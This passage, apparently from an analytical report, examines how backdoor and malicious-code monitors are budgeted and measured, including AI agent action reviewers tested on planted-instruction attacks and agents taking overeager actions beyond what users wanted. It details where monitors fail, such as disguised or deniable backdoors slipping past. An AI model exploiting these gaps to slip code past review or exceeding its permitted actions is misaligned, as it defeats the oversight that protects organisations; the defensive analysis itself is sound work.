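value = P(correct) × cost saved − verification cost − P(incorrect) × false-alarm cost

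The cost saved is the harm that the bug would have done. The verification cost is the time someone spends checking the comment, and the false-alarm cost is any further damage from a wrong one, such as lost trust or a delayed release. P(incorrect) is 1 − P(correct), so the value is positive when

P(correct) > (verification cost + false-alarm cost) / (cost saved + false-alarm cost)

If checking a comment costs 5, a false alarm costs another 5 and a real bug would cost 100, the reviewer should make any comment with at least a 10/105 (about 9.5%) chance of being right, even if it is probably wrong. Most comments would be well above this minimum, so the average precision would be higher.

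Catching a backdoor saves so much money that the threshold is close to zero. If an audit costs $300, a missed backdoor costs $600,000 and false alarms cost nothing, the threshold is the 1 in 2,000 given earlier. It rises to about 1 in 1,000 if each false alarm also costs $300 in delays. Auditor error raises it too, because an audit that misses the backdoor saves nothing. If auditors recognise 70% of backdoors, auditing backdoored code saves $420,000 on average, and the threshold is 1 in 1,400 when false alarms cost nothing.

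OpenAI's preference for precision therefore doesn't apply to backdoors. A monitor that flagged only changes it rated more likely than not to be malicious would miss most of the changes worth auditing. The argument about trust still applies. If too many false alarms make auditors careless, the cost of a false alarm grows with each one, and a fixed number in the formula will understate it.

A team with a fixed budget usually has to stop auditing long before the cost-based threshold, and its stopping point implies a price for audit time. In the invented organisation, a second set of 50 audits a week would raise the average number of flagged backdoors from 0.86 to 1.20. With a 70% chance of recognising each one, the extra audits would catch about 0.24 more backdoors a week. At $600,000 per backdoor, that is worth roughly $143,000 a week, or about $2,900 per audit. An audit costs $300, but by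 not paying for the extra ones the organisation acts as if each cost more than $2,900.

On the same figures, auditing would remain worthwhile up to about 370 changes a week. An organisation that finds this absurd may have overestimated how many backdoors it receives or how much harm each would do, and both are very hard to estimate. But if it believes the figures, it should hire more auditors. A company can also use the implied price to compare teams. If another audit would be worth $2,900 in one team and $400 in another, moving audit hours to the first team would prevent more harm at no extra cost.

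### Making audits shorter

Making each audit shorter lets the same budget cover more of them. The monitor can point to the suspicious lines, as Lily does. It can supply an input that triggers the backdoor, so the auditor can watch the program misbehave and only has to decide whether that was deliberate. Or it can explain why it flagged the change.

If such help cut each audit from 12 minutes to four, ten hours would cover 150 changes. The monitor could then flag about 70% of the backdoors. If auditors still caught 70% of those, they would stop 49% of all backdoors, up from 30%.

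The risk is that the auditor checks only the code the monitor pointed to. Suppose the explanation refers to the wrong code for one backdoor in five, and the auditor misses all of those. The organisation would stop 39%, which is still better than 30%. The shorter audits would stop less than 30% only if the explanation misled the auditor on more than about 38% of the flagged backdoors.

The bug-finding experiment by McAleese and colleagues gives some idea of how people use explanations. They trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to comment on code, and gave its comments to some reviewers as a first draft. These reviewers wrote much more comprehensive reviews than those who worked alone. They reported fewer invented problems than the model did by itself, but more than unaided reviewers did.

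But the reviewers and the model together caught only about as many bugs as the model alone. The reviewers often deleted comments from the draft and seldom added new ones, so they were useful mainly for filtering out false alarms. An auditor who works this way will clear many honest changes quickly but will rarely find a backdoor that the monitor's explanation missed. These results come from 2024 models and short snippets of code, so the relative contributions of reviewer and model may be different now.

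An explanation can also change what people consider a problem. McAleese and colleagues took answers from ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated flawless and selected those in which CriticGPT reported a problem. In 24% of cases, a second person who read the criticism agreed that it revealed a substantial problem. In a separate test without the criticism, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6%. Much of the difference is probably due to real problems that people had missed, but persuasive wrong explanations would also have raised the 24% figure.

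Explanations don't always save time. Trębacz said that several times she had thought the reviewer's comment on her own code was wrong, and only after an hour of investigating did she find it was right. An auditor limited to 12 minutes would have dismissed the same comment as a false alarm. A team could reduce this risk by letting auditors hold a change for a longer audit instead of accepting or rejecting it.

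According to Trębacz, some developers have begun to treat a clean automated review as proof that the code is safe. This would be a serious mistake with a backdoor monitor, because at the invented organisation's setting, 57% of backdoored changes pass without a flag. If developers do their ordinary reviews less carefully because of the monitor, some backdoors that a colleague would have noticed will get through.

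### More code for each reviewer

All these calculations take the number of changes as given, but AI tools are increasing that number quickly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

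If the invented organisation's changes and audit hours grew in the same proportions, the monitor's detection rate would fall to 27%, as in the earlier example of doubled volume. If auditors recognise 70% of the backdoors they review, the organisation would stop 19% of all backdoors, down from 30%.

At the real company, human review became less common and less thorough.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
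|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. With more changes to review, people probably examined each one less closely than before. An approval without comment isn't necessarily careless, though, since good code may not need any.

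He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These findings are mildly reassuring about ordinary bugs but are almost no evidence about backdoors, because developers can reverse or fix only what they notice.

AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, and received about 9% more human comments, than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Some of the extra time may have been spent waiting instead of working. The company was unusually enthusiastic about using AI and set no limit on its spending, so volume may grow more slowly elsewhere.

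Surveys and open-source data show similar pressure elsewhere. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI help had no reviews or comments from anyone but the author.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at open-source projects for AI research and development. People reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a small number of very prolific contributors probably account for it. A team could audit a minimum share of each contributor's changes, so that even the most prolific contributors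 are checked.

Automated review hasn't clearly reduced the burden on the developers who use it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) compared developers' use of AI for reviewing with how much difficulty they had keeping up, and the results did not support the idea that AI review removes that difficulty. Interviews suggested that developers may turn to AI review because they already have too much to read.

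## How detection rates are measured and reported

The invented organisation's detection rates come from an assumed ROC curve, but a real team has to measure its own. Researchers often summarise their measurements as an AUROC, but a team that can audit only one change in 200 learns very little about a monitor from that figure.

### Why a high AUROC can go with a low detection rate

Suppose the scores of honest and backdoored changes each follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution. The two curves have the same spread, but the one for backdoored changes lies m units higher. At a threshold t, the monitor's rates are

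false-positive rate = 1 / (1 + e^t)

detection rate = 1 / (1 + e^(t − m))

The logit of a rate p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of its odds. The logits of these two rates are −t and m − t, so

logit(detection rate) = logit(false-positive rate) + m

The invented monitor uses this formula with m = 5. At any threshold, the odds that it flags a backdoored change are e^5, or about 148, times the odds that it flags an honest one. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the odds are 1 to 99 for an honest change and 148 to 99 for a backdoored one, so the detection rate is 60%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the odds for a backdoored change are 148 to 999, so the detection rate is 13%.

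Parodi, Verda and colleagues (2022), in *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve*, use the same curve for medical tests. If D stands for e^m, the area under it is

AUROC = D / (D − 1) × [1 − ln D / (D − 1)]

With m = 5, this comes to 0.97, so a random backdoored change outscores a random honest one 97% of the time. But in a week with 10,000 changes, a backdoored change that outscores 97% of the honest ones still has 300 of them above it in the queue. The team can audit only 50, so it would not reach the backdoored change.

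The AUROC is the detection rate averaged with equal weight over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. About half of the invented monitor's AUROC comes from false-positive rates above 50%, where the team would have to audit more than 5,000 changes a week. The range within the team's audit budget, up to 0.5%, contributes 0.0013. A monitor that caught nothing in that range but matched the invented one everywhere else would have an AUROC of 0.971 instead of 0.973.

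*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) recommends reporting the detection rate at a low false-positive rate for attacks that guess whether a particular record was in a model's training data. One simple attack had a balanced accuracy of 60%, well above chance, but identified no training records at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The paper also recommends drawing the ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which give rates such as 0.1% and 0.01% as much room as 10%.

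Malware detectors can also have a high AUROC but a low detection rate when few false positives are allowed. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (Nguyen, Raff and colleagues, 2021) reports both the full AUROC and the area under the curve below a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Dividing the second area by its largest possible value gives the average detection rate in that range. On one collection of program files, a logistic regression model had an AUROC of 0.98 but an average detection rate of zero in that range. A neural network with a slightly lower AUROC, 0.97, averaged 41%.

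A low AUROC can be just as misleading. Suppose a monitor identifies half of all backdoors with certainty and scores the rest no better than chance. Its AUROC is only 0.75, but it catches half of the backdoors even on the smallest budgets. The earlier hypothetical monitor catches far fewer on those budgets.

The full AUROC has the advantage of using all the test data. The partial area below a 0.1% false positive rate depends on a few high-scoring honest items, so it varies more by chance. Parodi and colleagues therefore recommend comparing full AUROCs when both curves have the equal-spread shape, because a curve that is higher anywhere is then higher everywhere, and comparing partial areas when the shapes differ. *LeakBoost* (2026), a study of attacks on training data, reports the partial area as a main result and the full AUROC as a supplement.

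### Unequal spread and the danger of extending the line

If the scores of backdoored changes have s times the spread of honest scores, the formula becomes

logit(detection rate) = [logit(false-positive rate) + m] / s

On a graph of the two logits, this is still a straight line, but with a slope of 1/s instead of 1. The table compares three monitors with different spreads. In each case, m is set so that the monitor catches 60% of backdoors at a false-positive rate of 1%.

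| Spread of backdoored scores | AUROC | Detection at 10% false positives | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice that of honest scores | 0.92 | 83% | 60% | 32% |
| The same | 0.97 | 94% | 60% | 13% |
| Half that of honest scores | 0.99 | 99% | 60% | 1.5% |

The monitor with the lowest AUROC is the best of the three when the audit budget is small. A wide spread of suspicion scores is quite plausible for backdoors, because a monitor may give a hard-coded password a high score and a deniable backdoor an unremarkable one.

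Estimating the detection rate at a 0.01% false-positive rate from a measurement at 1% is risky, because a single test result doesn't show how widely the scores are spread. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues set thresholds for four target false-positive rates in tests on 4.2 million files.

| Target false-positive rate | Detection by boosted decision trees | Detection by a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81% | 98% |
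| 0.1% | 53% | 94% |
| 0.01% | 23% | 90% |
| 0.001% | 10% | 80% |

Assuming equal spread, the formula would have predicted from the neural network's result at 1% that it would catch about 2% at the strictest setting, where it actually caught 80%. The formula can also overestimate detection. For the logistic regression model with an AUROC of 0.98, it predicts about 20% detection at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, where the model caught essentially nothing.

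Even with equal spread, the shape of the curves matters. Normal and logistic scores give only approximately the same ROC curve, although Parodi and colleagues treat the two as identical, and the approximation is poor at low false-positive rates. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, normal scores with the invented monitor's AUROC would give 35% detection, compared with 13% for logistic scores. The formula is good for showing how a budget affects detection, but a team needs test data at its own false-positive rate.

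### Detection at a rate the team can afford

For a team with a fixed audit budget, the most useful figure is the detection rate at the false-positive rate the budget allows. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) reports the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate alongside the AUROC, and notes that random guessing would score 1% on the first measure and 50% on the second. The first measure applies only at a 1% false-positive rate, so a team with a different budget needs the full ROC curve.

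The reported detection rate also depends on whether the testers chose the threshold in advance, as a team using the monitor has to. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues found that earlier malware researchers had either chosen thresholds on the test set or not explained their choice, and that choosing on the test set could change the reported detection rate by more than 30% of its value. When they set the threshold on separate data for a false positive rate of 0.1%, their decision trees produced a rate of 0.15%, which is 50% more false alarms than intended.

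False positives increase when the separate data used to set a threshold is scarce. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) examined software that detects break-ins from records of how programs, files and network connections interact in *Where the Numbers Come From*. One detector's threshold was the highest score from a period without attacks. When they kept only a sample of the scores from that period, the median number of false positives rose from 2 to 464, although the detector had not changed.

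Testers can also use test results to choose the model itself. Training produces several saved versions, and Moon and colleagues found that some published code keeps the one that does best on the test attacks. Without this advantage, four detectors' scores fell by 0.16 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their ranking stayed the same. A comparison can therefore rank detectors correctly and still greatly overstate how well they work.

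*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports the share of vulnerable functions that a model misses, rather than the share it detects, when its false-positive rate is at most 0.5%. The five models trained on PrimeVul, the paper's collection of vulnerable and safe functions, missed between 89% and 92%. Yet their accuracy was about 97%, slightly below the 97.3% of a model that never flagged anything. These models are old, so the results are no guide to current ones, but they show how much the choice of measure matters.

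### What the other measures reward

A monitor can achieve perfect recall, also called the detection rate, by flagging everything. Precision is the share of flagged items that are actually backdoored, and a monitor can score highly on it by flagging only the most obvious backdoor and missing the rest. Precision also depends on the base rate, so precision in a test where half the items are backdoored is almost useless for predicting precision in daily use.

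F1, which combines precision and recall, also has this dependence. *AEGIS* (2026) gives the example of a test set with 435 vulnerable functions and 435 repaired ones. A model that labels every function vulnerable has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, although its false-positive rate is 100%. The model with the highest F1 may also miss more vulnerable functions than another model when false positives are limited. On an older collection that Ding and colleagues used for comparison, the model with the highest F1, 0.68, missed 69% of vulnerable functions at the 0.5% limit, while a model with an F1 of 0.67 missed 62%.

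Neither balanced accuracy nor g-mean squared depends on the base rate. Balanced accuracy averages the detection rate and the share of honest items that pass, while g-mean squared multiplies them. A monitor that flags everything or nothing therefore has a g-mean squared of zero, but one that flags at random can score as much as 0.25. The measure comes from OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), and *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) uses it to judge how much a monitor can learn from a model's written reasoning.

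The next table applies these measures to the invented monitor at several settings.

| False-positive rate | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | G-mean squared | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.0% | 92% | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| 1% | 99.0% | 79% | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 71% | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 56% | 0.13 | 0.04 |

Accuracy and F1 are highest at the strictest of these settings, where the monitor catches 13% of the backdoors and most of the audit budget goes unused. Balanced accuracy and g-mean squared both peak at a false-positive rate of 7.6%, where the monitor would flag about 760 honest changes a week. None of these four metrics depends on the audit budget, so a team that tuned its monitor to maximise any of them would choose the wrong threshold.

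Balanced accuracy weights a one-percentage-point rise in false positives the same as a one-percentage-point rise in misses. In the invented organisation, the first adds 100 wasted audits a week and the second adds 0.02 missed backdoors. If an audit cost $300 and a missed backdoor cost $600,000, the weekly costs would be $30,000 and $12,000, so the two would differ even without a fixed audit budget.

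Some measures are calculated directly from the audit queue. Moon and colleagues report precision among the B highest-scoring items, where B is the number of alerts that auditors can check. Multiplying this precision by B gives the number of backdoors found. The measure requires a completed list, so it suits only teams that audit in batches.

Another measure is the number of false alarms an auditor has to clear before the first true find. It is easy to understand and closely matches an auditor's experience, but it rewards a monitor for one easy catch and ignores every other backdoor. It also depends heavily on how many backdoors the test contains. In a test with 10,000 honest changes and one backdoor, the invented monitor would typically rank about 67 honest changes above the backdoor. With two backdoors, the typical count before the first find is 28, and with ten it is five. Moon and colleagues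 use a stricter count, the smallest number of alerts that includes at least one from every attack. A single well-hidden attack can make this number very large.

### Reading Datadog's figures

Datadog's results for its pull-request monitor show how much a reader can work out from a few published measures. Lamb and colleagues report a balanced accuracy above 93.5% and a false-positive rate of 0.03%, but no overall detection rate. The missing figure follows from the definition of balanced accuracy:

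detection rate > 2 × 93.5% − 99.97% ≈ 87%

This estimate hardly depends on the false-positive rate. If the true rate were 0.5%, the detection rate would have to be above 87.5%.

The post also reports an accuracy above 99.3%. If the real figures are close to these minimums, about 5% of the test items were malicious, because a higher share would have produced more errors. The post gives the size of the test set only as "hundreds" of pull requests. A guess of 600 would mean 31 malicious ones, of which the monitor caught 27. With so few malicious cases, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 70% to 96%.

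A set of this size can't establish a false-positive rate of 0.03%. Even if the monitor raised no false alarms on 570 honest pull requests, the true rate could still be 0.5%. At 0.03%, three months of daily use would produce around 36 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within about a third. The post doesn't give a count of false alarms from daily use, so readers can't check the figure.

### How many test items are enough

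If a monitor's false-positive rate is p and its errors are independent, the chance that it raises no false alarms on n honest items is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A team that sees no false alarms in n honest items can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

A test that produces no false alarms gives only an upper limit on the false alarm rate. Estimating the rate itself requires some false alarms, and Nguyen, Raff and colleagues suggest using a test set large enough to expect at least 100. The standard error is then about 10% of the rate.

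| False-positive rate | Honest items needed to rule out a higher rate, if none raises an alarm | Honest items needed to expect 100 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.03% | 10,000 | 333,000 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 10,000,000 |

The last row shows the rate that PyPI needed in 2022. PyPI received 20,000 releases a week then, so the smaller test would have taken 15 weeks and the larger one almost ten years.

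Tests that are too small tend to make a monitor look more accurate than it is. If the true false-positive rate is 0.03%, a test on 1,000 honest items has a 74% chance of finding no false positives, and the testers may report a rate of zero. *Improving Zero-Day Malware Testing Methodology Using Statistically Significant Time-Lagged Test Samples* (2016) warns that tests tend to be too optimistic when they use fewer than 100,000 samples to measure very low false-positive rates, or fewer than 1,000 to measure detection rates.

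Measuring a detection rate takes fewer items than measuring a false positive rate, because detection rates are rarely as close to zero. With 100 backdoored items, a team can measure a detection rate of 43% to within about 10 percentage points. Getting within 3 points takes about 1,050 items, and few teams have that many realistic backdoors.

Copies and repeated runs don't count as separate items. Lily's 8,640 runs on honest code covered only 432 commits. Running the same commits another thousand times would give a very precise estimate for those commits but add almost no information about new ones.

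### Finding out what the monitor missed

In daily use, audits of flagged changes reveal false alarms but not misses. Datadog's trial therefore couldn't show how many attacks raised no alert.

One solution is to audit a small random sample of the changes that the monitor did not flag. Suppose a team audits ten of these a week for a year and finds no backdoors. By the 3/n rule, after 520 audits the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of unflagged changes contain a backdoor. If auditors recognise only 70% of the backdoors they examine, the limit rises to 0.8%.

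For the invented organisation, a limit of 0.6% would be 57 missed backdoors a week. The true number is 1.14, but a year of random audits isn't enough to distinguish the two, and has only about a 6% chance of including even one backdoored change. To bring the limit down to the true rate, the team would have to audit about 26,000 unflagged changes without finding a backdoor, which would take 50 years at ten a week.

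Random audits are still worth a few hours because they could reveal a gross failure, such as a monitor that has stopped reading a whole type of file. The team will find more backdoors for the same effort if it concentrates on changes just below the threshold. It can still estimate the overall miss rate if it picks some changes at every score level and weights each find to account for how likely the change was to be picked. But the sample will still contain few low-scoring backdoors, which are the ones the monitor is worst at detecting.

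### Seeded backdoors

Seeding provides test cases even when real backdoors are rare, and it can test the auditors as well as the monitor. If the invented organisation inserted ten harmless backdoors a week, it would have 100 results in ten weeks. The monitor would flag about four of each week's ten, so the test would use about four of that week's 50 audits.

The seeds would also raise the share of flagged changes that contain a backdoor, real or seeded, from one in 59 to about one in eleven. Because of the low-prevalence effect, the auditors' measured detection rate may be higher than it would be without the test.

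Seeding can measure how often people catch dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks with Claude Code, a coding agent that normally asks the user to approve risky commands. The experimenters replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests.

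The testers refused only six commands that the classifier would have allowed, so using both would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. The results come from the company that sells the classifier. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Approving a command takes seconds, while an audit takes minutes, so the 13.6% is not an estimate for auditors.

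The detection rate measured in a seeded test depends on the mix of backdoors that the defenders insert. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of backdoors with explicit triggers and 20% of deniable ones. If four-fifths of the seeded backdoors have explicit triggers, the measured rate is 80%. If four-fifths of real backdoors are deniable, the monitor catches only 35% of them overall. Defenders should report a separate rate for each kind so that readers can recalculate the overall rate for a different mix, though these rates won't cover kinds that the defenders didn't think to insert.

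### Real traffic for false alarms, synthetic cases for detection

OpenAI's Auto-review is a typical example of how companies combine real and invented cases. The company's coding agent, Codex, runs inside a sandbox that limits what it can change. Before Codex acts outside the sandbox, a second agent approves or rejects the action instead of a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports four main results for these reviewed actions.

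| Measure | Source of the cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Actions approved | Real internal use | 99.1% |
| Overeager actions rejected | Synthetic | 90.3% |
| Actions caused by planted instructions rejected | Synthetic | 99.3% |
| Sequences with at least one action rejected | MonitoringBench [Hard] | 96.1% |

Real traffic contains too few dangerous actions to measure detection, so it is hard to avoid measuring the approval rate and the detection rates on different populations. A reader can't use these rates to calculate the monitor's precision (the share of its rejections that are correct) without knowing how often real actions are dangerous. If one reviewed action in 10,000 were dangerous and the monitor caught 90% of these, about 1% of its rejections would be correct.

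The approval rate isn't quite a false-positive rate either, because the researchers compared the reviewer's decisions with actions that users had approved, and some of those approvals may have been mistakes. The rate also depends heavily on which actions are counted. Auto-review approves 99.1% of the actions it reviews, but 99.93% of all actions go ahead, including those that stay inside the sandbox and are never reviewed. The same rejections are therefore 0.9% of reviewed actions or 0.07% of all actions.

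The choice of synthetic cases also affects the detection rate. The 99.3% figure covers three types of attack that use planted instructions. When the researchers included all types, including deleting or altering data, it fell to 90.2%. They say most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to reject. That may be right, but it means the detection rate depends on a judgment about what the monitor should catch.

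Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier test of its classifier gave a false-positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The two sets contain different kinds of action, so this doesn't prove that synthetic cases are easier to catch. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The real set also includes only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

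### Catching one of several attempts

The figure of 96.1% in the Auto-review results counts a whole sequence of actions as caught if the reviewer would reject any one of them. This is a different measure from detection per item, and it is usually higher. As with the parts of a split change, if the monitor catches each of n independent attempts with probability p, its chance of catching at least one is

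1 − (1 − p)^n

The invented monitor flags 43% of backdoored changes. If one person submits five, it has a 94% chance of flagging at least one. Similarly, a reviewer that catches 28% of dangerous actions would catch at least one in 96.1% of sequences that contain ten. A reader therefore can't compare a rate per sequence with a rate per item without knowing how many attempts each sequence contains.

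Which of the two is more useful depends on what the organisation does after catching a backdoor. If it checks everything else the person has submitted, catching one backdoor may expose all five. If it only rejects the one change, it must catch the other four separately, and the chance of stopping all five is 0.43^5, about 1.5%.

The formula overstates the chance of detection when attempts resemble one another. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of one kind of backdoor and 6% of another, and the two kinds are equally common. It catches 43% on average. But if each attacker uses only one kind, the chance of catching at least one of five attempts is about 63%, not the 94% the formula gives. If all five are near-copies with the same score, the chance stays at 43%.

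The same problem affects tests in which no attack succeeds. An outside company ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against Anthropic's classifier and the models it protects, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If all 720 were independent, the 3/n rule would put the success rate of such attacks below about 0.4%. If the ten attempts at each scenario always ended the same way, there would be only 72 independent results, and the limit would be about 4%.

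False alarms accumulate over many submissions, as catches do. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, a developer who submits 200 honest changes has a 63% chance of at least one flag, if the errors are independent. A rule that treats a person as suspicious after a single flag would therefore flag most repeat attackers, but also most of the busiest honest developers. Testers evaluating such a rule have to count false positives per person too, using honest people who submit as many changes as the attackers do.

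## Why published detection rates are hard to compare

The monitors described so far have detection rates from 43% to 98%, but these figures are weak evidence about which monitor is best. Each team chose its own threshold, honest code and backdoors, and some counted commits while others counted whole packages. The table lists the main results. The package classifier is the one Montaruli and colleagues built. The last two rows are pull-request reviewers that Chen, Wang and colleagues tested in *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) on MalPR-Bench, a new collection of pull requests.

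| Monitor | Unit judged | Honest items | Backdoored or malicious items | False-positive rate (alerts per 10,000 honest units) | Detection rate | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lily, commits | Ten-minute run on a commit | 432 commits, 8,640 runs | 13 commits, 260 runs | 0.2% (20) | 90% | Its developers |
| Lily, releases | Ten-minute run on a release | 50 releases, 1,000 runs | 50 releases, 1,000 runs | 4.3% (430) | 83% | Its developers |
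| Package classifier, strict threshold | PyPI release | 91,608 | 216 | 0.088% (9) | 43% | Its developers |
| Package classifier, looser threshold | PyPI release | 91,608 | 216 | 0.85% (85) | 83% | Its developers |
| Package classifier at a company | Release | 1,596 | 0 | 2.9% (288) | Not reported | Its developers |
| MalGuard, test collection | Package | About 2,000 | About 1,930 | About 0.4% (40) | 98.4% | Its developers |
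| MalGuard, new uploads | Package | About 64,235 | 113 found | 0.05% (5) | Not reported | Its developers |
| Datadog | Pull request | "Hundreds", including malicious ones | About 5% of the test set | 0.03% (3) | Above 87% | The vendor |
| PRGuard with DeepSeek | Pull request | 50 | 63 | 8% (800) | 78% | Its developers |
| CodeRabbit | Pull request | 6 | 31 | 0 of 6 | 77% | PRGuard's developers |

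Some of these figures are calculated. MalGuard's 0.4% follows from its precision and detection rate, and Datadog's detection rate and share of malicious items are the estimates worked out earlier. Everyone who measured the rates had a stake in the result, including the developers of a CodeRabbit rival, who measured CodeRabbit's.

### What 10,000 units contain

Datadog has nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, so its number in brackets is roughly a week's false alarms. For the other monitors, 10,000 units can be a very different amount of code.

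Suppose each release bundles 200 commits, so 10,000 commits make up 50 releases. At Lily's rates, checking every commit would raise about 20 false alarms, and checking only the releases would raise about two, even though the false positive rate per release is over 20 times higher. The release alarms may take longer to clear because the auditor has to consider the changes from 200 commits. Lily's short reports reduce that work, but a single score for the whole release does not.

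Rates also depend on whether a study counts packages or releases. Montaruli and colleagues collected 91,949 releases of 38,567 packages. At the strict threshold, their classifier raised 81 false alarms, which is 9 per 10,000 releases but could be as many as 21 per 10,000 packages if each came from a different package. *MalGuard* describes its 64,348 uploads as packages, but Montaruli and colleagues found far fewer packages in a period of similar length, so some of the uploads may be repeated releases of the same package.

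The time per alert matters as much as the number of alerts. The package classifier's nine alerts would take nine minutes to review at PyPI's one minute per report, but Datadog's three alerts would take 36 minutes at the invented organisation's 12 minutes per change.

Lily's rates also depend on whether one result means a single run or all 20 runs of a commit. Seven of the 432 honest commits, or 1.6%, triggered an alarm in at least one of their 20 runs, as did all 13 backdoored commits. A project that ran the test 20 times on every commit and acted on any alarm would have a detection rate of 100% and about 160 false alarms per 10,000 commits, compared with 90% and 20 if it ran the test once per commit.

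The term "false-positive rate" can mean different things. *Killing Two Birds with One Stone* (2023) reports false-positive rates of 81.5% on PyPI and 64.2% on npm for its package detector, Cerebro. These are the shares of flagged packages that turned out to be honest (1 minus precision). Cerebro scanned 923,638 package versions and raised about 4,500 false alarms, so its false-positive rate in the usual sense, the share of honest packages that are flagged, was about 0.5%. That is about 49 false alarms per 10,000 package versions, compared with the more than 8,000 a reader would expect from taking 81.5% at face value.

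### The threshold and the honest examples

GuardDog, a rule-based scanner, caught 6.63% of malicious packages in Montaruli and colleagues' test and 82.6% in MalGuard's. Its false-positive rate was 1% in the first test and about 3.7% in the second, inferred from its precision of 95.6%, so the looser threshold probably explains part of the gap. The two teams also used different packages, and perhaps different versions of GuardDog's rules. Nobody has measured how much each difference contributed.

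The choice of honest examples can make a test easier, and the published rates don't show this. MalGuard's researchers treated a package as honest if it had been on PyPI for more than 90 days and had over 1,000 downloads. Few malicious packages last that long or become that popular. A classifier could therefore do well by distinguishing established software from hastily made uploads, without recognising anything malicious.

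MalGuard's false-positive rate was about 5 per 10,000 on new uploads, compared with 40 per 10,000 in the test collection, although the test-collection figure rests on only about eight false alarms. The researchers did not count the malicious new uploads that MalGuard missed, so its detection rate on new uploads is unknown. Quoting the 98.4% detection rate from the test collection alongside the 0.05% false-positive rate from new uploads would combine results from two different tests.

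Cerebro's developers tried to find out what their detector had missed. They asked the registries for lists of known malicious packages, but PyPI didn't keep one and npm refused to share its list.

Lily's honest examples may also have been easy because only 337 of the 432 commits appear to have changed any code. Leaving out the others would raise the false-positive rate only slightly, from 0.20% to 0.25%. A bigger uncertainty is that the test runs covered only about 32% of the relevant lines on average. Honest code that never runs can't cause an alarm, so better test inputs could increase both detection and false alarms.

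### Where the malicious code came from

Datadog reports that its monitor caught 100% of the malicious commits linked to known npm compromises in the company's collection, compared with an estimated rate above 87% on the broader test set. The npm attacks may have been easier to catch, since someone had already recognised all of them.

Attackers can reduce the detection rate much further by disguising their code. When Montaruli and colleagues automatically disguised the malicious packages in their test collection, their best classifier's detection rate fell from 95% to 24%. Training on disguised examples brought it back to 87%.

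The age of the malicious code can even change which detector performs better. MalGuard compared a random forest, which combines many decision trees, with EA4MP, a detector built on a fine-tuned language model. When packages from all years were mixed and split at random into training and test sets, the random forest caught slightly more malicious packages. When both detectors were trained only on packages from 2021 and 2022, EA4MP performed much better than the random forest.

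| Test packages | Random forest | EA4MP |
|---|---|---|
| All years, random split | 98% | 95% |
| 2021–2022, trained on the same years | 82% | 91% |
| 2024, trained on 2021–2022 | 52% | 71% |

EA4MP already beat the random forest on packages from the same years as its training data, so the passage of time doesn't fully explain its lead. The random forest may need more examples than the 1,281 malicious packages from the early years. But both detectors got much worse on newer malware, and a random split hides this. Testing in date order is a better guide for a team buying a monitor, because the team will use it on future attacks.

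When attackers upload near-copies of one package, a random split can also put some in the training set and others in the test set. This can inflate the detection rate, because the classifier has effectively seen some of the test code before. Near-copies also reduce the number of independent test cases. If 20 of the 216 malicious releases on PyPI were near-copies from one campaign, catching or missing that campaign would change the detection rate by 9 percentage points.

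### Wrong labels and accidental clues

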